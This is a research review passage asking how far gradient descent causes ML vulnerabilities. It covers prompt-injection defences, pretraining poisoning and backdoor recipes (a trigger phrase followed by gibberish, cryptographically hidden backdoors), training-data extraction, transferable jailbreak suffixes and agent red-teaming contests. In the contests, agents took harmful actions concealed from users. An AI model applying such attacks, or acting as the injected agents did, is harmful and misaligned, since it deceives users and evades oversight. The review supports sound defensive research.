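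The distributions are certain to overlap somewhat for single tokens, because a word has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Later layers also take context into account, and the researchers assume that the distributions overlap there too. They also argue that a finite amount of training cannot guarantee the same behaviour for every possible encoding of a text. Their conclusion rules out a guarantee of safety but does not give a success rate for attacks. It does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately or leave decisions about permissions to outside software.

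The assumption about later layers matters because the stream usually includes markers that developers add to show where a user's message or a web page begins and ends. If outsiders cannot forge these markers, a simple program could use them to separate the sources perfectly.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that language models do not reliably use the labels that mark where each piece of text comes from. They measured which source a model's internal activity associated with each piece of text. Text written in a user's style registered as the user's even when its label marked it as the output of a tool. The degree of confusion also predicted whether an attack would succeed. This confusion is possible because models receive all text in a single stream, but they could have used the labels to tell the sources apart, so the training is also at fault.

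### Training models to separate or rank instructions

Many developers try to prevent prompt injection by adding simulated injections to the training data. *SecOPD* (2026) explains that this trains the model to respond to an input containing an injection as it would to the same input without one. Meta SecAlign, one of these defences, uses DPO to favour answers that ignore the injection. Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks got past it, but Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate by repeatedly adjusting their attack to the defended model. They broke 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this way, most of them with success rates above 90%.

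*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Averaged over several defences for one small model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where adversarial training gives real robustness only if the attack adapts to the model during training. OpenAI has trained language models on the same principle. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, with the system's operator first, followed by the application's developer, the user and any tools. The model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. During training, another model kept writing new conflicts that the current version handled badly.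 Robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, while the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model at the same time as the models it attacked. In a controlled comparison, this produced more robust models than training against an attacker that did not learn. OpenAI used the resulting attacker to help train GPT-5.6. On one difficult kind of attack, GPT-5.6 was 95.9% robust, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, though the two models differ in many other ways.

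In a separate exercise, the same attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. That result may overstate the model's robustness, because GPT-5.6 had been trained on this attacker's earlier work. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the model's input by giving data tokens a different initial representation from instruction tokens. They split the list of numbers representing each data token into pairs and turned each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a rotation by 90 degrees. They then fine-tuned several models with and without the rotation, on the same ordinary examples and with no simulated attacks. The models without the rotation had special marker tokens around the data instead. Across four sets of fixed attacks, the rotation reduced the average success rate in every case, from 14.7% to 4.9%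 in the best and from 45% to 36% in the worst.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, in *Heads of Security*. A model has many attention heads, and each gives every token a weight. They added gates to each head that multiply the weights of trusted and untrusted tokens by different learned factors between 0 and 1. The head then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the shares from 50% each to 91% and 9%.

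The researchers trained only the gates, with the same data and objective as SecAlign, the training recipe behind Meta SecAlign. The table shows how often injections succeeded on one benchmark when the attacker had no access to the model's parameters:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
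| GPT-OSS-20B | Gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gates | 0% | 1% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks showed no difference between a model with no defence and one with the best defence tested. Adaptive attacks showed a very large difference, although both defences used gradient descent, the same data and the same objective. This is strong evidence that the way a model handles its input contributes to prompt injection. The experiments do not show that gradient descent is harmless, because none of them replaced it, but a developer can clearly reduce the flaw a great deal without replacing it.

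The figures probably overstate how well the gates work, because the attacker that trained against them rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. An attacker who had the model's parameters could still reach a 50% success rate with about three times as much computation. With the gates, Llama-3.3-70B also completed only 18% of one set of tasks, instead of 34%. The rotation did worse in the same study, almost completely removing GPT-OSS-20B's ability to use tools.

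Shilov and colleagues also point out that some tasks require a model to follow outside instructions, such as a guide to installing software. A model cannot tell an honest guide from a malicious one by separating instructions from data, so for these tasks the protection has to come from limits on what the system may do.

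## Poisoned data, backdoors and memorised data

Poisoning, backdoors and the extraction of training data offer another test of whether gradient descent causes vulnerabilities. If one of these attacks also works on models trained without gradient descent, the vulnerability it exploits must have a broader cause.

### Poisoning without gradient descent

Poisoning works even on a program that only counts. Suppose 100 of a spam filter's training messages contain the word "meeting" and 2 of those are spam, so the filter gives a message with that word a 2% chance of being spam. An attacker sends 400 spam messages containing the word, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. Now 402 of the 500 messages with the word are spam, or about 80%, and the filter starts to block legitimate messages about meetings.

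In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a more capable learner. Training a support vector machine means solving an optimisation problem with a single best set of weights. Any algorithm that solves the problem exactly finds the same weights, so the weakness cannot come from the update rule. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker copies a training picture and gives it the label of the other class.
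2. The attacker calculates how the best weights would shift if the copied picture changed slightly, and how that shift would affect the error on a separate set of pictures.
3. The attacker changes the picture a little in the direction that raises this error most.
4. The attacker solves the training problem again with the changed picture, and repeats the process until the error stops rising.

The researchers tried this on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training pictures. In their example runs, one added picture raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker follows a gradient even though the learner doesn't. The attack assumes the attacker knows the training data and can choose the false label. A spammer often can't choose the label, because recipients label the emails.

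Poisoning can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pre-trained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text. The models' quality on clean text fell roughly in proportion to ε^a, where a was not a whole number. This was unexpected, because the damage to a smooth model near its optimum would normally grow as ε², so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter.

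The researchers derived fractional powers for a form of ridge regression, a linear method whose weights come directly from a formula, so this kind of scaling does not require gradient descent. Their version has data with occasional extreme values and a cap on how much any one example can count. In one case, damage grows as the amount of poison raised to the power 0.6, so halving the poison removes only about a third of the damage. The same mechanism may operate in language models, with limited training time acting as the cap, but this is still a hypothesis.

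### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had previously described poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls. A fixed share of a larger collection means more documents, so large models had seemed harder to poison.

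They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

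The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

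A near-constant number of poisoned examples is less surprising when the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data. If a word occurs only in 250 spam messages, the counting filter will treat it as a certain sign of spam whether the other messages number a thousand or a billion, because none of them contain the word. Clean data can dilute what a model learns about common words, but it has little effect on what the model learns about a trigger missing from that data. The result may therefore reflect how rare the trigger is, and a learner without gradients could show it too.

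Gradient descent does seem to affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In a further experiment, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch (the group of examples used for one update), the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. In fine-tuning, too, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

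The study covered simple backdoors in models of at most 13 billion parameters, and did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a base model into a product. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also put models of up to 4 billion parameters through the later training, using clean data. A backdoor planted during pre-training survived and was stronger in larger models, but it weakened sharply when the share of poisoned data fell.

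Getting documents into a training collection also takes more effort than writing them, because developers filter what they gather from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to alter between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents past these filters, which it considers feasible with automated comments. Developers can make this attack harder by choosing their sources more carefully, without changing how they train.

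### Backdoors that poisoning can plant

A planted backdoor is the clearest example of a flaw in a single model. If a developer trains a second model with the same method and architecture but clean data, the trigger should do nothing. Hu and colleagues tested this, and their clean models never showed the planted behaviour. The training method therefore does not produce the backdoor by itself, although it is how the attacker's data changes the parameters.

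The learning method also limits which backdoors poisoning can plant. A trigger can be a fixed phrase or a secret rule that many different inputs satisfy. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that poisoning cannot install a rule that is impractical to learn. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule.

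Kaneko tested this with two secret rules for lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One checks whether the number in a secret position is at least 512. The other multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, divides the sum by 1,024 and checks whether the remainder is at least 512. The attacker and the defender each fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

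| Secret rule | Attacker's models on their training lists | Attacker's models on new lists | Defender's models on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorised much of the training data but did not learn the rule. Gradient-based training fails here because averages over the data give almost no information about which of the many possible rules is right, and this failure protects the model. Bubeck and colleagues used the same argument in their proof about hard tasks.

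Backdoors can still be hard to remove despite the proof, because the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, each with the correct label, and an attacker can make those hard to find. The proof also does not cover backdoors that someone plants by editing the parameters or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, then sells this service to applicants. The researchers proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can hide the backdoor from any efficient test, in two senses.

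The first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If a few unimportant digits in an application make up a valid signature, the checker overrides the usual answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Someone who examines the network's parameters might still notice the checker. Further training won't necessarily remove it, because the researchers showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

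The second construction remains hidden under full inspection but works only for certain networks. In the main version, the first layer consists of neurons that output cos(2π(g · x + b)), where g and b are chosen at random and then fixed. Training sets only the weights that combine these outputs. The company draws each g from a rigged distribution, so that g · k is close to a whole number plus one half, where k is a secret list of numbers. If an applicant adds k to the input, every cosine shifts by about half a cycle and changes sign. The score therefore changes sign too, which turns a refusal into an approval.

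To tell the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable. Apart from rigging the numbers, the company can train exactly as the bank asked, on the bank's own data. The backdoor works whichever method sets the output weights, even one designed to resist adversarial examples. A trustworthy source of random numbers would therefore protect the bank where a better training method would not.

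This backdoor has a practical weakness, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k. Ordinary networks also train their first layer, and the researchers left open whether the backdoor could survive that training.

### Natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors

Some clean models have weaknesses that work like planted triggers. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, ran contests in which teams tried to tell clean models from models with backdoors. For the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. Such models made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds they examined.

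A false alarm may come from a flaw in the detector, so the programme also attacked some of the models directly. It used software to search for small patches that would change a traffic-sign classifier's answer when placed on a sign. For some poisoned models, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from those rediscovered triggers, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. These natural weaknesses were therefore real but less reliable. Plain black patches and random patterns generally worked less well than the optimised patches.

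The report suggests that natural weaknesses arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass. In a test on satellite pictures, a classifier's error rate for military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the one with the strongest effect, which exaggerates the difference. The difference may also be due to something that varies with the hour, such as the region.

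Clean models that the detectors wrongly flagged had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, so a defence against one attack may make another harder to detect. The report does not establish a cause, and none of these tests replaced gradient descent with another training method. Any method that learns from data containing a shortcut could use that shortcut.

### Why an accurate model may have to memorise

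A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its whole training set, so gradient descent is clearly not necessary for memorisation. Vitaly Feldman asked whether an accurate learner could avoid memorising altogether. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) counts a label as memorised if the model gives it after training on the example but probably would not if the example had been missing. One can measure this as a difference between two probabilities:

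P(right label | trained with the example) − P(right label | trained without it)

Feldman's argument concerns data with a "long tail" of rare cases. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training pictures, and the world contains 2,000 rare kinds of object, each making up one picture in 10,000. Each kind belongs to one of two classes, and nobody can infer its class from the other kinds. On average, about 736 of these kinds appear in the training set exactly once, and together they make up 7.4% of new pictures.

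A learner can get those new pictures right if it memorises the single example of each kind. Otherwise it has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. This is true for any update rule, because the data contain nothing else about those kinds.

The learner also cannot determine in advance which single examples are worth memorising. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones look alike in this respect. Memorising may also help a model combine rare features it has learned separately, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025).

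*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that every algorithm with nearly the best possible accuracy must memorise the only examples of their kind in its training data. It cautions that the proof may not carry over to typical datasets. Memorising a label also involves much less information than memorising a whole picture or page, so these results do not show that strangers can recover training data from every accurate model.

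### Recovering data from the parameters

Gradient descent's implicit bias creates one route for recovering data. Because gradient flow tends towards a stationary point of a margin problem, as Vardi explains, its final parameters approximately satisfy an equation, up to their overall scale:

θ = Σ λ_i × y_i × (gradient of score(x_i) with respect to θ)

The sum runs over the training examples x_i with labels y_i, and each λ_i is a weight of zero or more. An attacker who has the parameters θ can search for examples and weights that make the two sides match. In 2022, Haim and colleagues used this idea to recover recognisable training pictures from small image classifiers.

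This is possible because the attacker can have more equations than unknowns. A network with 4 million parameters gives the attacker 4 million equations. If the developer trained it on 500 colour photographs with 3,072 brightness values each, there are only about 1.5 million unknowns, including the weight of each example. For a large training set, there may be too few equations. Even when there are enough, the answer may not be unique. For instance, the two-neuron network stored only the sums of its positive and negative examples, and different examples can have the same sums. Examples beyond the margin have a weight of zero, so they do not affect the equations.

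This attack depends closely on the training method, because a different optimiser can lead to a different margin problem and so to a different equation. The general risk remains even where the equation no longer applies, since another method may store its training examples more explicitly, as nearest neighbours does.

Attackers can extract training text from a language model without access to its parameters. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to print passages of its training data by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. Memorising training text lowers the usual error measure for language models. A model that gives each token of a passage a probability of 0.99 has an error of about 0.01 per token, whether it predicts the passage from general knowledge or from memory. Any method that minimised this error closely would likewise favour memorising passages that are otherwise hard to predict.

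### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much one example can affect the result of training. A training procedure has this property if, for every set A of possible models and every example,

P(model in A | with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(model in A | without it) + δ

and the same holds with "with" and "without" exchanged. A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual way to achieve this with gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the update in three steps:

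1. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result for the update.

Suppose one unusual example in a batch of 1,000 has a gradient of length 50. In ordinary training, it can move the average gradient by 0.05. With C = 1, it can move the average by at most 0.001, and the noise helps to hide that change.

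The noise makes learning harder. If its standard deviation is 1 for each parameter before averaging, it is 0.001 afterwards. In a network with a million parameters, the total length of the noise is then about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, which is as large as the average gradient can be. A batch of 100,000 examples would reduce this length to 0.01 but require 100 times as much computation per update.

Any private method must lose some accuracy, whether or not it uses gradients. In the example with rare kinds, a model that has not seen the single picture of a kind misclassifies it half the time. If δ is zero, seeing the picture can reduce this error rate by a factor of at most e^ε. The error rate is therefore still at least 18% with ε = 1, and at least 45% with ε = 0.1. Strong privacy removes most of the accuracy gain from memorising these kinds.

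A developer who can accept lower accuracy on rare cases can therefore limit the leak and still use a form of gradient descent. The guarantee applies to one example at a time. For a secret that appears in 100 documents, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(100ε), so developers also need to remove duplicates. For the same reason, the method guarantees very little protection against an attacker with 250 poisoned documents.

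### Data in shared gradients

Hospitals or phone owners sometimes train a model together without pooling their data. In one arrangement, each participant computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a central server. The gradient can reveal the data even if the finished model does not.

If a neuron in the first layer computes s = w · x + b, and the error changes at the rate r as s grows, then the gradient for the weights w is r × x and the gradient for the offset b is r. Dividing the weight gradient by the offset gradient gives the input x. For example, if the weight gradients are −0.8 and 0.2 and the offset gradient is −0.4, the input was (2, −0.5). This works exactly for a single example, as long as r is not zero. With several examples, the server receives the sum of their gradients and has to separate the examples. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can often do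 this by starting with random inputs and adjusting them until their gradient matches the one received.

The attack needs gradients, but the vulnerability comes from sending them to someone who should not see the data. Training the same model on one secure computer avoids it. Participants who share gradients can reduce the risk by combining them under encryption, so that the server sees only the total, or by adding noise as in private training. Sending other summaries instead of gradients would not necessarily help. For example, if a clinic with one patient reported its average blood pressure, it would reveal that patient's reading.

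### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student's preference for owls increased, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model.

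A theorem in their paper explains why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start with parameters θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step Δ_T, which lowers some error measure, such as one that rewards praise for owls. The student then takes one small step Δ_S to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on any inputs at all. Let J be the table of rates at which those outputs change with each parameter. The argument has three steps:

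1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J × Δ_T, because the two models differ only by the teacher's step.
2. The student's gradient step is proportional to Jᵀ × J × Δ_T, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged.
3. Multiplying the two steps entry by entry and adding up gives a positive number times ‖J × Δ_T‖², which cannot be negative.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, so to a first approximation its step cannot raise the teacher's error. If the chosen inputs reveal any of the teacher's change, the student also moves partly towards the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and step 3 no longer guarantees a positive result. Two networks may use their neurons differently to do the same task, so a change that favours owls in one may do something unrelated in the other.

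The theorem covers a single small step, while real fine-tuning takes many. The mechanism is closely related to gradient descent but may not be unique to it. A random search that kept only small changes improving the student's imitation of the teacher would also tend to move in the gradient's direction on average. A developer can avoid the known route of transmission by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. Filtering the lists for mentions of owls would not help, because the lists contain no such mentions.

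### How far each attack depends on the method

| Attack or weakness | Dependence on gradient descent | Where the flaw mainly lies | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | None in general. It also works on support vector machines and counting filters | The data and whoever can add to them | Controlling data sources |
| Planted backdoor | None in general, though gradient descent limits which rules poisoning can plant | One model and its descendants | Retraining from trusted data and random numbers |
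| Natural weakness that resembles a backdoor | Unknown | Probably shortcuts in the data, possibly with the rest of the recipe | More varied data and testing |
| Memorising rare examples | None for data with a long tail | The task and the shortage of examples | Private training, with some loss of accuracy |
| Reconstruction from the margin equation | Strong. The equation follows from gradient descent's implicit bias | The training method, with a small training set | Keeping the parameters secret, or private training |
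| Recovering data from shared gradients | Complete, but only if someone shares the gradients | The system for joint training | Encrypted totals or added noise |
| Subliminal learning | Strong in the theorem, though other methods that take small steps may show it | The method together with a shared base model | A teacher from another base model |

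## Whether one attack works on many models

If an attack made against one model also works on models that other developers built independently, the models probably share a weakness. Researchers call this "transfer". Transfer alone cannot show that gradient descent causes the weakness, because today's models also have similar training data, architectures and error measures.

### What transfer can show

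The cat-and-dog classifier helps explain what transfer depends on. The attack on it lowered a cat photograph's score by 5, from 2 to −3. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size and also gives the photograph a score of 2, but its weights have the same sign as the first classifier's at only a share a of the pixels. The same altered photograph then lowers the second score by

5 × (2a − 1)

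If the signs agree at 80% of the pixels, the score falls by 3 and the second classifier also labels the image "dog". If they agree at half the pixels, as they would by chance, the effects cancel and the score stays at 2. But a failed transfer does not show that a model is safe. The second classifier is just as fragile as the first, because an attacker who knew its weights could lower its score by 5.

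The signs could agree because of the data, since two classifiers trained on the same photos would both tend to give positive weights to pixels that are brighter in cats. A programmer could get similar weights without gradient descent by comparing the average cat photo with the average dog photo and choosing +0.01 wherever the cat photo is brighter. The attack would then transfer between a gradient-trained model and one made by hand. Papernot and colleagues saw similar transfer from gradient-trained models to a decision tree.

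Transfer would be stronger evidence that gradient descent causes the vulnerability if attacks worked across gradient-trained models with unrelated data and architectures, but not on models trained in other ways on the same data. The comparison would also need each model's error rate without an attack, because a model that already fails often will also fail on attacks made for other models.

### One change for many pictures

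An adversarial example usually relies on a change designed for one picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would fool a network on most pictures. Their program worked through 10,000 training photographs from ImageNet. Whenever the current change failed to fool the network on a photograph, the program added the smallest extra change that would, then reduced the total if needed to stay within a limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255.

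The researchers did this for six networks and tested each result on 50,000 new photographs. The table shows how often the network's label changed:

| Network the change was made for | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
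| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

The highest transfer rates were between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Architecture therefore seems to affect transfer, but even very different networks shared many vulnerabilities. All six networks learned from ImageNet by gradient descent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the training method.

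Each network also had many such weaknesses. When the program processed the photographs in a different order, it found another change that worked but pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained VGG-F further, using ten of these changes to alter some of the photographs. A newly calculated change still altered 76.2% of the network's labels, compared with 93.7% before. This repair still used gradient descent and helped a little, but it was much weaker than full adversarial training.

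Those networks are now old, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, still describe deep networks as susceptible to such perturbations. They propose a stronger attack that varies the model's parameters and the data during the search for a perturbation, so that the result depends less on one fixed network.

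### Text that worked on several chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a similar effect in language models. Their program searched for a suffix, a string of text that made a model likely to agree when someone added it to a harmful request. It optimised each suffix on 25 requests and on two or four small downloadable models at once. The researchers then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots with 388 other requests:

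| Chatbot | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figures are not comparable with the rest, because the researchers took eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. The difference between Claude 1 and Claude 2 is more informative. The same company made both, but the suffixes that often worked on Claude 1 almost never worked on Claude 2.

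Shared data may explain part of the transfer. The small models included Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the high success rates on OpenAI's models. Shared data is probably not the whole explanation, because in another comparison, suffixes made against models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of commercial chatbots.

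Transfer also depended on when the search stopped. Success on the commercial chatbots rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then fell, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign that the suffix had begun to fit the source models too closely. An attack can therefore fail to transfer because of how it was optimized.

These results show how chatbots behaved in 2023. Matt Fredrikson, who co-wrote the paper and heads the security company Gray Swan, said in an interview that developers have since made their models substantially more robust (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

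### Models that represent text in similar ways

Training one model to copy another's answers might make the two share jailbreaks because it makes them process text alike. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

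They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that produced the most similar internal activity in a model. They then divided the number of these neighbours that two models shared by the total number that either had. If two models shared 50 of their 100 neighbours for a prompt, the result would be 50/150, or a third.

To measure transfer, the researchers applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. An automatic judge scored how harmful and useful each answer was. They then checked whether prompts with high average scores on one model also succeeded on another.

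No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so strong transfer does not require similarity. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. In three experiments, they trained a student model on the answers that a teacher model from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, but the student's representations still became more like the teacher's, and jailbreaks made against the student then worked better on the teacher.

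This is good evidence that training data can make jailbreaks transfer between models. Every model in the study was trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent cannot explain why some pairs share more jailbreaks than others, though it could help explain why the models have jailbreaks at all. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a fundamental flaw in how models represent text, beyond any gaps in their safety training. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a student model also picks up its teacher's style of answering, which could help a jailbreak transfer.

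Models built from the same base model are a simpler case. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether a jailbreak will carry over to a fine-tuned model, using only the internal activity of its base model. For descendants of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time, even for a descendant that was new to the program. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore inherit that model's weaknesses.

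### Images that jailbreak only one model

The strongest evidence against easy transfer comes from vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 of them, including 18 they built themselves, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used gradients to adjust a picture until a model that received it with a harmful request gave a harmful and useful answer.

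The attack worked on every model the researchers targeted, usually within 500 steps. But a picture made for one model had no effect on the others, even those with the same language model or image-processing network. They then made pictures to attack groups of eight models at once. Each picture took about as many steps to make as one for a single model and worked on all eight, but it failed on every model outside the group.

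Transfer appeared only between models that were almost identical:

| Difference between the attacked model and the target | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting parameters, extra training data | Partial transfer. The target's average harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model |
| The same model after more training | Partial transfer that faded. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, against 30% without an attack |
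| Same starting parameters, training in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
| Target closely resembles eight attacked models | Strong transfer, except to the model trained in two stages |

In these models, a small connector turns the vision network's output into a form the language model can use. Two-stage training trains the connector alone first, then together with the language model. In the third row, that difference was enough to stop the attack, so the attack may depend on details of the connector that vary from one training run to the next.

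Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that vision-language models may process their different kinds of input fundamentally differently from image classifiers or language models, but could not say precisely how. Angell and colleagues later found that attacks transfer better between models that are more alike internally, which fits the pattern. Text attacks may transfer more easily because different language models learn similar meanings for the same words, whereas each vision-language model's connector learns its own translation from images. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image attacks are impossible.

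The attacks fooled every model tested, which is consistent with a cause in the training method, the architecture or the task. But a picture that fooled one model worked only on that model and its near relatives. Retraining might protect a model from a known picture, but an attacker with access to the new parameters could probably make another.

### Public contests with AI agents

Laboratory studies of transfer mostly use models that anyone can download. Contests also cover commercial systems, and they draw hundreds or thousands of attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in March and April 2025. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, with tools such as a shop's ordering system or a clinic's records. Participants won prizes for making the models break their rules.

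The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model broke its rules in every kind of task. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of conversations, each of which could contain several attempts, when they typed to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of tasks when given one attack per task, and most did so in nearly all tasks when given ten. One template, which needed only a new request inserted for each task, worked in 45% to 58% of tasks on three of Google's models and in 33% on models from two other companies.

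A later contest focused on hidden instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

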